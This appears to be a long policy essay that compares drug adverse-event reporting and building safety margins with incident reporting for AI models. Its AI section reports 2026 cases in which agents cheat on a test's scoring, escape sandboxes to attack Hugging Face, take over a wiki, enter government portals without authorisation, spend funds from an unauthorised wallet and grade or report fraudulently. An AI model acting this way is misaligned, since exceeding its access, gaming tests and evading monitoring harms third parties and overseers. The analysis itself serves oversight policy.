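Engineers have tried to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the others can outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail independently on 1 input in 100,000, both will fail on only 1 in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli objected that confirming this independence would take the same impossible amount of testing. Using models from different companies has the same problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other developers' models, although it was especially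 prominent in Mythos 5.

One advantage of identical copies is that a developer that finds a correction for a fault can apply it to every copy it runs, whereas a drug company cannot change the pills that patients have already swallowed.

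## Adverse-event reporting after a drug is on sale

Regulators expect trials to miss rare harms, so they keep collecting evidence after they approve a drug. Much of this evidence begins with one person who suspects that a medicine caused an illness. Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme to collect such suspicions in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, according to *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, from the MHRA, the British drug regulator. The World Health Organization (WHO) established its international programme in 1968, according to its *Regulation and Prequalification*.

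### The route of a single report

Suppose a doctor in Leeds starts a patient on a new arthritis drug, and three weeks later the patient's skin turns yellow. Tests find no hepatitis virus, the patient rarely drinks, and the jaundice clears after the doctor stops the drug. The doctor can't be sure that the drug damaged the liver, but a suspicion is enough to file a Yellow Card report. Patients have also been able to report since 2005. Alison Cave, the MHRA's chief safety officer, writes in *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated* that the scheme receives about 60,000 reports in an average year. By November 2025 it had collected more than 1.3 million, and the MHRA says the public is now its largest source.

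The doctor's report also goes to VigiBase, the WHO's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre runs in Sweden. VigiBase held 42.4 million reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2025 (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*). FAERS, the FDA's database, held 26.3 million. Without duplicates, the totals were 39.5 million and 20.3 million. More than half of the reports in FAERS were also in VigiBase, so a researcher who finds the same pattern in both may be looking at the same patients twice.

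A single case of jaundice in a patient taking a drug is weak evidence that the drug caused it. In training slides for the Uppsala centre, Pia Caduff-Janosa suggests that three cases can be enough for a signal if they are fully documented, have few other possible causes, and show that the reaction stopped when the patient came off the drug or returned when they took it again. Reviewers then check whether the label already mentions the reaction, whether similar drugs cause it, and what other doctors have published.

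The centre sends its signals to national regulators, who decide how to respond. They can alert doctors, change the leaflet in the packet or take the drug off the market, as Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Communicating signals* explains. They may also do nothing, because another illness or medicine could have caused the reaction.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) processed about 1.77 million reports in 2025, including updates to earlier ones, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). EMA staff looked closely at 1,201 potential signals, closed about three quarters of them, and passed 33 to the agency's safety committee. National regulators supplied another 27. Of these 60 signals, 26 led to new information for doctors and patients, 12 needed only routine monitoring, and 21 were still under assessment at the end of the year. The remaining signal, which concerned older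 people who had needed hospital treatment after a live vaccine against the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya, led to a formal review of the vaccine.

The proportions look similar when we start from the reports. *Unknown adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reports in a hospital setting* follows 295 previously unknown pairs of drug and reaction from one hospital's reports. Eleven became signals, and eight reactions were added to the official product information. That is under 3%, although each addition informs every doctor who prescribes the drug.

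### Finding a pattern in millions of reports

Nobody can read 42 million reports, so software searches them for drugs and harms that appear together unusually often. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Here is an example with invented counts:

| | Reports that mention harm X | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 398,000 | 400,000 |

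Harm X appears in 3% of the reports on drug A (30/1,000) and in 0.5% of the reports on all other drugs (2,000/400,000). The ratio is 3%/0.5%, or 6. If the letters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for the four counts, reading across each row and leaving out the totals, the general formula is

ratio = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

DCVMN (2016), a network of vaccine manufacturers in developing countries, teaches its members this formula in a slightly rearranged form. With only 30 reports, chance could have shifted the ratio somewhat, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.2 to 8.6. Panajotovikj and Mestres flag a pair when the bottom of that interval is above 1 and there are at least five reports, so drug A would easily qualify. Many agencies now use more elaborate versions. The MHRA, the FDA and the Uppsala centre all use Bayesian methods, according to slides from the MHRA, partly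 because a ratio based on two or three reports can be very large by chance.

A ratio of 6 does not mean that drug A makes harm X six times as likely. Risk is the number of people harmed divided by the number who took the drug, and the database contains neither figure. If 10 million people took drug A and doctors reported half of the cases, 60 people suffered harm X, or about 1 in 170,000. If only 100,000 people took it and doctors reported 5% of the cases, 600 did, or about 1 in 170. The table would be the same either way. Even the true count would include people who would have fallen ill without the drug.

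The ratio can also change without any change in risk. Suppose a news story prompts 2,000 people to report headaches from drug A. The 30 reports of harm X now make up 1% of the drug's total, and the ratio drops from 6 to 2. Reports on other drugs can also hide a harm, which specialists call masking. If another drug became notorious for harm X and attracted 12,000 extra reports of it, harm X's share of reports on other drugs would rise to 3.4%, and drug A's ratio would fall from 6 to 0.9. Masking is a current concern because COVID-19 vaccines account for about 14% of all reports in VigiBase. Panajotovikj and Mestres left those reports out of their calculations.

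Finally, a high ratio may reflect the patients instead of the drug. People who take heart medicines have more heart attacks than people who take hay-fever tablets, and their doctors will report some of these attacks. The ratio is useful for deciding which case reports an expert should read first, and regulators mostly use it that way.

### The harms that nobody reports

To find out how many cases go unreported, researchers search intensively for drug reactions in a hospital or a group of practices and check how many reached the reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported. For serious reactions, the figure was lower in general practice, at 80%, but not in hospitals, where it was 95%.

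Multiplying the number of reports can't reliably correct for this, because estimates of the reporting rate vary widely. If doctors report 6% of cases, the 30 reports on drug A stand for 500 patients. But in the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of cases went unreported, which would put the number of patients anywhere from about 170 to 1,500. Other estimates differ, including one cited by Chen, Faviez and colleagues (2018) in *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*, in which FAERS had received 20–33% of the minimum number of serious events that researchers expected.

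Some failures to report are hard to excuse. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away in sheets, and medicines are its best-known cause. Canada had 674 cases in six years, but only 4% reached the national reporting programme (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*).

Under-reporting does more damage to signal detection when it is uneven. If doctors reported exactly 6% of every harm from every drug, all four counts in the table would shrink by the same factor and the ratio would stay at 6, though it would take longer to collect enough reports. But doctors choose what to report. In research that Aung and colleagues review, doctors' main reasons for not reporting a reaction were that it was already well known (76%), that it was trivial (71%) or that they weren't sure the drug had caused it (66%).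 They were most likely to report a serious and previously unknown reaction to a new drug.

This is a fairly sensible way for busy people to behave, and it gives regulators many of the reports they need most. It also means the system works best for harms that surprise doctors. They may never suspect the drug if a harm looks like ordinary bad luck.

### From the first report to withdrawal

Adverse-event reports have been enough to remove many drugs from sale. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for the best evidence available before each product was first withdrawn. Nearly all the withdrawals happened between 1953 and 2013.

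| Best evidence before withdrawal | Products |
|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 6 (1%) |
| Randomized trials | 27 (6%) |
| Non-randomized comparisons | 43 (9%) |
| Case reports | 330 (71%) |
| Reasoning from mechanisms, mostly animal studies | 56 (12%) |

The study's abstract gives the share for case reports, which it calls anecdotal, as 72%, slightly higher than the figure from the study's own counts. The share fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the last group contains only 26 products.

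These figures show that regulators will act on case reports, but they don't measure how well the reports detect harms. The study lists only drugs whose harms somebody noticed, so a drug that slightly increased the number of strokes without anyone suspecting it would still be on sale and missing from the list. Some of the withdrawn drugs may also not have caused the reported harms, since regulators seldom had a controlled comparison.

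The median time between the first published report of a reaction and the first withdrawal in any country was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Reported deaths did not always lead to faster withdrawal. An earlier study, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), covered 95 drugs that regulators or companies withdrew because of deaths. Of the 81 launched since 1950, 31 were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 38 (47%) took more than two years. First deaths were reported sooner for newer drugs, but the time between the first reported death and withdrawal had not consistently shortened in 60 years.

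These delays look worse in hindsight than they were, because the researchers started from drugs that eventually proved unacceptable and looked back to the first report. A regulator sees that report among thousands of others, most of which will not justify withdrawing a drug, and a mistaken withdrawal takes a useful drug away from patients. Still, two years is a long time to investigate a death. The researchers suggest that regulators consider suspending a drug during the investigation, which seems reasonable where patients have an alternative.

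Regulators also disagree with one another. Only 43 of the 462 products left the market worldwide, while 179 left it in only one country each. The first recorded death from metamizole, a painkiller, was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while patients in other countries kept taking it.

Few drugs are withdrawn after approval. In Canada, 22 of the 528 new drugs approved between 1990 and 2009 had been withdrawn by October 2013, according to *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014). The median time from approval to withdrawal was about three and a half years, and half of the 22 had received no serious safety warning before they were withdrawn.

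New warnings are much more common than withdrawals, for example among cancer drugs given accelerated approval by the FDA. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a stand-in measure, such as shrinking tumours, and asks for proof of benefit later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed all 52 new cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, the FDA had taken safety action on 36 of them (69%), with a median wait of 2.2 years for the first action. Thirty-three drugs gained new warnings or precautions, six gained a boxed warning (the most prominent kind), and two left the market for safety reasons.

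Without a comparison group of cancer drugs that took the ordinary route, nobody can tell how much of this is due to the faster approval. Requiring safety analyses may help to find harm. Of the 13 drugs whose FDA-required confirmatory studies had to include such analyses, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. But the FDA may have required the analyses because it was already worried about those drugs.

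### Vioxx and heart attacks

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis that was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Health Canada approved it in October 1999 and issued a serious warning about it in April 2002. Lexchin notes that it was the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada in 2003. Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004.

The painkiller rofecoxib caused heart attacks, which are common in the older people who take arthritis drugs. A doctor whose 68-year-old patient has a heart attack will suspect smoking, blood pressure and family history long before a painkiller. Case reports were therefore unlikely to expose the problem. Onakpoya and colleagues list rofecoxib among the few drugs withdrawn because of evidence from randomized trials.

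The first warning came in 2000 from a trial called VIGOR, in which Merck compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, to see which did less harm to the stomach. About 4,000 patients took each drug. Twenty patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, including three whom the original publication left out, compared with four on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, much as aspirin does, and that rofecoxib had not harmed it.

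A competing explanation was that drugs of this type might endanger the heart. In 1999 a team under Garret FitzGerald at the University of Pennsylvania had found that one of them, celecoxib, reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, which discourages clotting. These drugs do not affect thromboxane, which encourages clotting. Merck's explanation was also plausible, and a trial without a placebo group could not show which was right.

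APPROVe, a trial in which Merck was testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events. Among 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib had such an event, compared with 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patients a year. A doctor with 50 such patients would have expected one event every 16 months if they took rofecoxib and one every two and a half years if they did not, too small a difference for the doctor to notice. But David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

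### A rare clot after a vaccine

The AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine caused a harm hundreds of times rarer, and doctors found it within weeks. Britain began using the vaccine in January 2021, and the European Union authorised it at the end of that month. In early March, Austria suspended one batch after a nurse died and another fell ill. On 15 March, Germany paused all use of the vaccine.

The doctors noticed that patients had clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, and also had very few platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. The combination was strange because people who are short of platelets usually bleed. Many of the patients were also young and had been healthy, so their doctors had good reason to ask what had happened to them in the previous two weeks.

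Health services count the doses of a vaccine, so officials also knew roughly how many had been given, which they don't know for most drugs. German doctors had given about 1.6 million doses and reported seven cases of clots in the brain's veins. The Paul Ehrlich Institute, which regulates vaccines in Germany, calculated that about one case would have occurred without the vaccine. If one case is expected, the probability of seven or more occurring by chance is about 1 in 12,000.

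Six extra heart attacks would have been too few to notice. If 5 people in 1,000 have a heart attack each year, 1.6 million people will have about 307 in any two weeks, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by 17 or 18.

On 7 April the EMA concluded that the clots should be listed in the product information as a very rare side effect. Two days later a German team led by Andreas Greinacher published a likely mechanism. Patients had antibodies that activate platelets, as in a known reaction to the blood thinner heparin. The discovery gave doctors a test for the condition and a reason to treat it without heparin. Regulators had already acted on the reports and the dose counts.

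The rate in later British data was roughly 1 in 50,000 for people under 50 and 1 in 100,000 for older people. The trials before approval had given the vaccine to about 12,000 people, too few to make even one case likely. Governments weighed the same risk differently. Germany kept the vaccine mainly for people over 60, while Britain at first offered an alternative only to those under 30 and then, in May, to those under 40.

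### Counting the people who stayed well

The Vioxx case showed the need for a system that doesn't depend on someone suspecting a drug. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build one, and after a pilot the agency launched the full Sentinel system in 2016. It uses the records of insurers and health systems that cover well over 100 million people. These records list the prescriptions patients collected and the diagnoses they later received, so they include patients who took a drug and came to no harm. Adverse-event reports leave those patients out, and without them nobody can calculate how common an adverse event is among a drug's users.

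The organisations keep their own records in a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre sends them all the same program, and they run it and return mostly summary counts. Comparing these counts can reveal harms that case reports miss, such as extra heart attacks. Suppose the records contain 200,000 people who have just started drug A and 200,000 who have just started drug B, an older treatment for the same disease, and the program counts heart attacks in each group over six months. That gives 100,000 years of use for each drug. If there are 600 heart attacks on drug A and 400 on drug B, the rates are 6 and 4 per 1,000 patients a year. Chance would typically shift the gap between those counts by about 32 (√1,000), so a gap of 200 is very unlikely to be luck.

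An early test of the approach involved dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. The agency soon received many reports of serious and sometimes fatal bleeding. Doctors had known for half a century that warfarin causes bleeding and had little reason to report it, whereas dabigatran was new. In 2012 the FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare people starting each drug, and found that bleeding did not appear to be more common with dabigatran. A larger FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients, published in 2014, found that patients on dabigatran had about a third as much bleeding in the skull as those on warfarin, but 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and bowel.

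The two answers differed partly because the first analysis did little to adjust for differences between the patients. People in these databases are not randomly assigned to drugs, and analysts can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. Insurers' records, for example, contain little information about smoking and usually omit aspirin bought without a prescription.

Analysts also have to decide which diagnoses to count. In February 2021 no diagnostic code existed for clots with low platelets after a vaccine, because no one had yet described the condition. Some doctors had to notice and report it before analysts could search health records to measure how common it was.

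## Incident reporting for general-purpose AI

Like a drug, an AI model can fail after release in ways nobody tested for. Until recently hardly any government collected reports of such failures, and the public learned about them from journalists, lawsuits and the companies themselves. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) compares this with social media, where platforms never had to report harms systematically, so policymakers knew little about the damage until it had become a crisis.

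### A design borrowed from drugs, aviation and cybersecurity

The brief's three authors and a fourth colleague also published a fuller design. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the rules of 11 systems, including the FDA's drug database and NASA's system for aviation. They list six things that any reporting system has to settle, and for AI they suggest roughly the following:

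- Events: at first, companies would have to report only a few severe kinds, such as safety-critical failures, unexpected malicious behaviour and security breaches.
- Information: reports would follow a common structure, with clear criteria and a portal that is easy to use.
- Reporters: the companies that develop the models would have to report. Businesses that build on the models, and ordinary users, could do so voluntarily.
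- Deadline: they propose none for AI, but they cite a US law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyberattack, and a rule that gives makers of self-driving cars one day to report a crash.
- Access: a central office would pass each report to the agency that knows the field, and researchers and the public would see anonymized data.
- Penalties and protections: a company that reported promptly and openly could be safe from punishment, unless it had been wilfully negligent.

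Supporters of a narrow mandatory reporting duty argue mainly that a vague one produces bad data. Companies that don't know what counts as an incident will report either very little or everything, and officials will then struggle to find the serious cases. The European Medicines Agency, which has decades of practice, sifts more than a million drug reports a year to find a few dozen safety signals. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024. A narrow duty also costs companies less, which makes them more likely to cooperate. Lawmakers could widen the list of reportable incidents later, as California has done several times with its data breach law.

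Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that this could divert scarce resources from existing dangers, such as bias, to speculative ones. Voluntary reports are meant to fill the gap, but people file them only if it is safe to do so. The aviation system protects pilots who report a near miss from having their licences suspended. That protection will be harder to copy for AI. A pilot who reports a near miss has usually hurt nobody, whereas an AI company may be reporting a break-in at another organisation, and that organisation will not want the law to excuse the company.

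### The duties now in law

The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance firm.

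| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: models with systemic risk | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | National market authority, or the EU's AI Office if one company made both the system and the model under it | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after the company becomes aware | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery |
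| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, under a voluntary code | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| In force in December 2026? | Not in practice | Yes, since August 2025 | Yes, since January 2026 |

For high-risk systems, a serious incident is a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. The amending law, which took effect in July, postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and by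 12 months for products such as medical devices, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law firm Cooley gives August 2026 as the original date for full compliance, so companies will probably not have to file serious-incident reports before December 2027.

The duty for general-purpose models matters more here but is vaguer. The Act requires developers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but sets no number of days. OpenAI has signed a voluntary code of practice that does. The code allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their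 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
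3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Members of the public can also submit reports, but the state has to review only those from developers, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

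Both governments have followed the advice to keep compulsory reporting narrow but have mostly ignored the advice on public access. EU reports go to the authorities, not the public, and California exempts its reports from the state's public-records law. From January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an anonymized summary each year. Outside researchers can search the FDA's drug reports for patterns the agency has missed, but they will not be able to search the AI reports in the same way.

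### What happened in 2026

The best-documented incident began in a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. In May and June, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) used a hidden message board to exchange ideas for cheating, and found a way onto the internet. Staff didn't notice for weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Staff cleaned up the compromised system, but the agents got out again two days later, unnoticed. OpenAI shut them down only after they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

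OpenAI and two independent firms published reports on the attack on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, the Los Angeles Times reported.

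Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective uncovered a second episode from public records. They found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly known about the episode for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI has since filed an incident report in Brussels, but the Commission would not tell reporters when the company sent it.

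In Australia, an OpenAI agent that was researching healthcare costs got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that neither side has found evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The prime minister said that it had also written files to a government server, which OpenAI's account did not confirm. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based largely on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, gives the dates:

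| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing old records |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's signals intelligence directorate |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

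The Australian prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A legal deadline would have removed only a small part of the delay. Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, about 58 passed before OpenAI knew that anything had happened. Under a 15-day rule like California's, the email would have been due around the end of August, some 11 days before it came. The agency took another 11 days after reading the email to ask OpenAI for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra.

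Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, and that it had usually taken months to find or disclose them. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A second AI model grading the agent's work marked some of the resulting answers correct. Gailmard and colleagues had warned that a reporting duty works only if the people who must report can recognize an event when it happens. OpenAI relied partly on software to do this, and the software was unreliable. In October the company disclosed that another automated grader had tried to upload fraudulent reports.

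OpenAI says it has since strengthened its security, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such activity. These changes should help with detection, which was the slowest step.

The new laws probably did not require any of these disclosures. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". California's law applies even to models that a company uses only internally, but three of its four categories of incident require that someone was harmed. The fourth is the closest match to the Hugging Face case, though lawyers could dispute whether it applies.

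The EU's definition is broader, but the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, as Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never released. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though it isn't obvious that an accidental escape onto the internet counts as a test. The Next Web also notes that an agent can behave in ways nobody intended without causing measurable harm, as on the German wiki, in which case no deadline clearly applies.

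### What is easier than with drugs

A company that runs a model on its own computers can record every request, answer and action, and search those records later. OpenAI found the Medicare breach two months late by going through old records, and Anthropic searched its transcripts for more incidents like its own break-ins. Drug regulators depend on someone suspecting the drug and filing a report, and most reactions go unreported. If no doctor wrote down a symptom, regulators have no record of it to search.

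The records may include the model's written reasoning. In another of the October cases, a model paid for something using a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. The log contains reasoning that first questions whether the model had permission, then argues that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because the wallet's details were public. Investigators can't be sure that this text reflects what produced the payment. Written reasoning may also become less useful to them, since OpenAI found that the reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

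Developers also know how much people use their models, so they can turn counts of reports into rates, which drug databases have never been able to do. Suppose model A prompts 40 reports of some harm over 8 billion conversations, and model B prompts 10 over 500 million. The rates are 5 and 20 reports per billion conversations, so if users of both models are equally likely to report the harm, it is four times as common with B. Gailmard and colleagues consider usage totals essential for judging how serious a set of reports is. But California requires a report to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, so a developer can comply without saying how many people used the model.

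Developers can investigate an AI incident by running the model through a copy of the original situation hundreds of times and changing one detail at a time, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with simulated versions of the UK hacking test. In medicine, giving a patient a suspected drug again is sometimes the best way to confirm that it caused a reaction, but it is often too dangerous. The copy has to be realistic enough for the model to respond as it would to the original situation. Because the original model must also still exist, the EU's rules for high-risk AI forbid a company from altering a system in ways that could affect the investigation without first telling the authorities.

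Finally, a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June. But drug withdrawals took years mostly because it took that long to convince people they were necessary, and being able to remove a model quickly doesn't shorten that delay.

### What is harder

Drug regulators share a standard dictionary of medical terms, so a report of liver failure from Leeds can be counted with one from Lagos. AI has no equivalent. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) classifies the Hugging Face attack as an "AI incident" because it caused direct harm. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) says it wants to align with the OECD "wherever possible", but the EU's own reporting duty may not cover the attack. OpenAI labels some of its cases critical, while METR's *Documented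 AI Agent Incidents* grades overreach and deception in four tiers, according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Drug safety researchers use software to find unusual pairs of drug and reaction. Nobody can run similar software on AI incidents until companies use the same categories.

Some harms will go unreported because no individual can see them. If a chatbot with hidden instructions, like the one Velez and colleagues built, slightly shifted the views of an electorate, no user would have anything to report, just as no single doctor could see that Vioxx was causing heart attacks. The FDA's Sentinel system can find such harms from drugs because insurers' records connect a prescription to what later happened to the patient. A chatbot's logs stop when the user closes the window, so they might show that the model gave bad medical advice, but not whether anyone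 followed it. Connecting the logs to health or voting records would seriously invade users' privacy, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that even monitoring individual requests raises privacy problems.

Models also go out of date faster than the reports come in. The cryptocurrency payment happened on 26 June, OpenAI discovered it in September, and the public heard about it in October, when the company already had a newer flagship model. Unlike a drug warning, which stays useful for as long as doctors prescribe the drug, a warning about an AI model may concern a model that few people still use. However, a fault that comes from how a company trains its models can reappear in the next one.

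The advantages of logging apply only to hosted models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own machine, where no company can record what it does or switch it off. Ansari examined 20 ways of governing AI while it is in use and found that 15 already have a commercial technical basis at the large providers, but that those that depend on a provider's platform lose their effect when people run open-weight models themselves. Reporting for such models would depend on users and victims, as it does for drugs, and no manufacturer could recall every copy.

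The hardest problem is that reporting systems rely on harm that has already happened. Germany could pause the AstraZeneca vaccine while the total harm was still small, because the cases arrived one at a time. Copies of an AI model share their faults and can act together, as about 700 agents did against Hugging Face, so the first serious event might be very large. If a law requires reports only after 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the first report could come too late to be of much use.

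Near misses are therefore more useful to report for AI than for drugs, and a reporting requirement can still be narrow. Gailmard and colleagues list an American system to which pilots and air traffic controllers must report near mid-air collisions, even though nobody has been hurt. Lawmakers could similarly require a report whenever a model gets past an access control without permission, including during testing. That rule would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the hospital data. It might have missed the one involving the German wiki if anyone could edit the site's pages.

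## How building codes set safety margins, and where they have failed

Engineers have to make most safety decisions before anyone moves into a building, so they can't wait for incident reports. They calculate how strong the building should be and add a margin. Builders were choosing margins long before they could do this calculation.

### Rules of proportion

Late Gothic masons derived most of a church's dimensions from the span of its choir. *Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006) quotes a manuscript that sets the thickness of the wall at a tenth of the span and the depth of the buttresses at three tenths. A choir 10 metres across would have walls 1 metre thick and buttresses 3 metres deep, and doubling the span would double both.

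In 1638, Galileo argued against designing a large building by copying the proportions of a smaller one. If a builder doubles every dimension of a structure, its weight rises eightfold, but the area of material carrying that weight rises only fourfold. The stress therefore doubles, and a large enough copy of a sound building should break under its own weight.

Huerta thinks Galileo was right about beams and wrong about vaults. The stone in a vault usually carries far less than the load that would crush it. Vaults fall because they lose their balance. Each stone pushes on the next, and the line of that push has to stay inside the masonry all the way to the ground. That depends on the vault's shape, not its size, so proportions that work for a span of 10 metres also work for 100.

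The masons' rules controlled a structure's proportions, which was the right approach for masonry, although nobody could yet have proved it. But the rules worked only for masonry. An iron or steel beam fails when the stress in it gets too high, so Galileo's argument applies to it in full, and nineteenth-century engineers needed a different kind of rule.

### The factor of safety

To apply a "factor of safety", a designer calculates the stress that the expected loads will cause and keeps it below the strength of the material divided by the factor. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term comes from an 1858 book by the engineer William Rankine, according to *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006). In the following decade, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

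Bruce Ellingwood, who later led the reform of American practice, gives a typical example in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*. Designers might keep the stress in steel below 60% of the level at which it starts to deform permanently, a safety factor of 5/3. Ellingwood calls this factor a value judgment that code writers based on experience, and adds that "no one knew what the risk of failure was". *A history of the safety factors* (2011) calls it strange to calculate stresses to within 0.01% and then add a margin of 50% to 100%.

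Ellingwood nevertheless thinks judgment works well as long as a technology is stable or changes slowly. If a safety factor is too low, some structures fail, and code writers can raise it before engineers build many more. When designs change quickly, engineers may build a generation of structures before a weakness shows up in the first one. Over the past century, code writers have generally lowered their safety factors as calculation improved.

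Hansson lists five things that the factor has to cover:

1. loads heavier than anyone expected
2. material weaker than anyone expected
3. errors in the theory of how the structure fails
4. ways of failing that nobody knows about
5. human mistakes, for instance in the design

Engineers can measure how much loads and materials vary, but they can't measure the other three in the same way. A single number has to allow for all five.

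A single factor also gives some structures much more protection than others. Suppose two roofs are each expected to carry a load of 100 units, and the designer applies a factor of 5/3, so both can hold about 167. One is a heavy concrete roof that weighs 80 and is expected to carry 20 of snow, and the other is a light roof that weighs 20 and is expected to carry 80 of snow. If twice the expected snow falls, the load on the heavy roof is 120 and it stands, but the load on the light roof is 180 and it collapses. Engineers know the weight of a roof quite accurately before they build it, but they can't know how much snow will fall on it.

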